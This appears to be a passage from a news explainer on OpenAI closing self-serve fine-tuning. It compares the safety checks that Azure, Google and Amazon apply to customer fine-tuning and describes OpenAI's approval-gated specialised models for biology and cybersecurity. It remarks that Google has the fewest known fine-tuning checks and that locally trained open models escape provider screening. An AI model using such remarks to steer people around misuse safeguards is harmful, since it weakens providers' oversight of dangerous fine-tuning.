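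Customers can't move a fine-tuned model from OpenAI to Azure, so they have to train again there and pass Azure's own checks.

According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer who pauses a job gets a usable checkpoint only after safety evaluations are complete, as with OpenAI's reinforcement jobs. Microsoft also lets a customer's ordinary staff train models, but only people with an owner's role can deploy them. This protects a company from its own employees but does not prevent misuse by the company itself.

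Sawers reported in May that companies could still fine-tune Gemini on Google's Vertex AI and Claude on Amazon's Bedrock, and neither provider is known to have announced a closure since. OpenAI's models became available on Bedrock on 1 June, but the announcement covers sending them requests and does not mention training them. OpenAI's closure may therefore push some customers towards Google, the host with the fewest known checks on fine-tuning. Others can train open models on their own machines, where no provider can check the fine-tuning.

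### Custom work for large customers

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it still trains models for individual large customers, as it did for SK Telecom and Harvey. Its notice covers only the "self-serve" platform, and its 2024 announcement, updated on 8 May, still invites companies that want more customisation to contact the team. OpenAI could easily continue this work for a few large companies without announcing it.

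OpenAI has meanwhile begun selling its own specialised models. On 30 October it released GPT-6 Rosalind for biological research, and on 5 November GPT-6 Cyber for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. OpenAI offers Rosalind only to organisations it has approved, and its cyber models have also required approval. Customers cannot change the weights of either model through these programmes. OpenAI decides what the models learn and who may use them, so it has no customer training files to screen. The retailer's needs are too ordinary for a specialised model, so it will have to put its house style and returns policy into a prompt.
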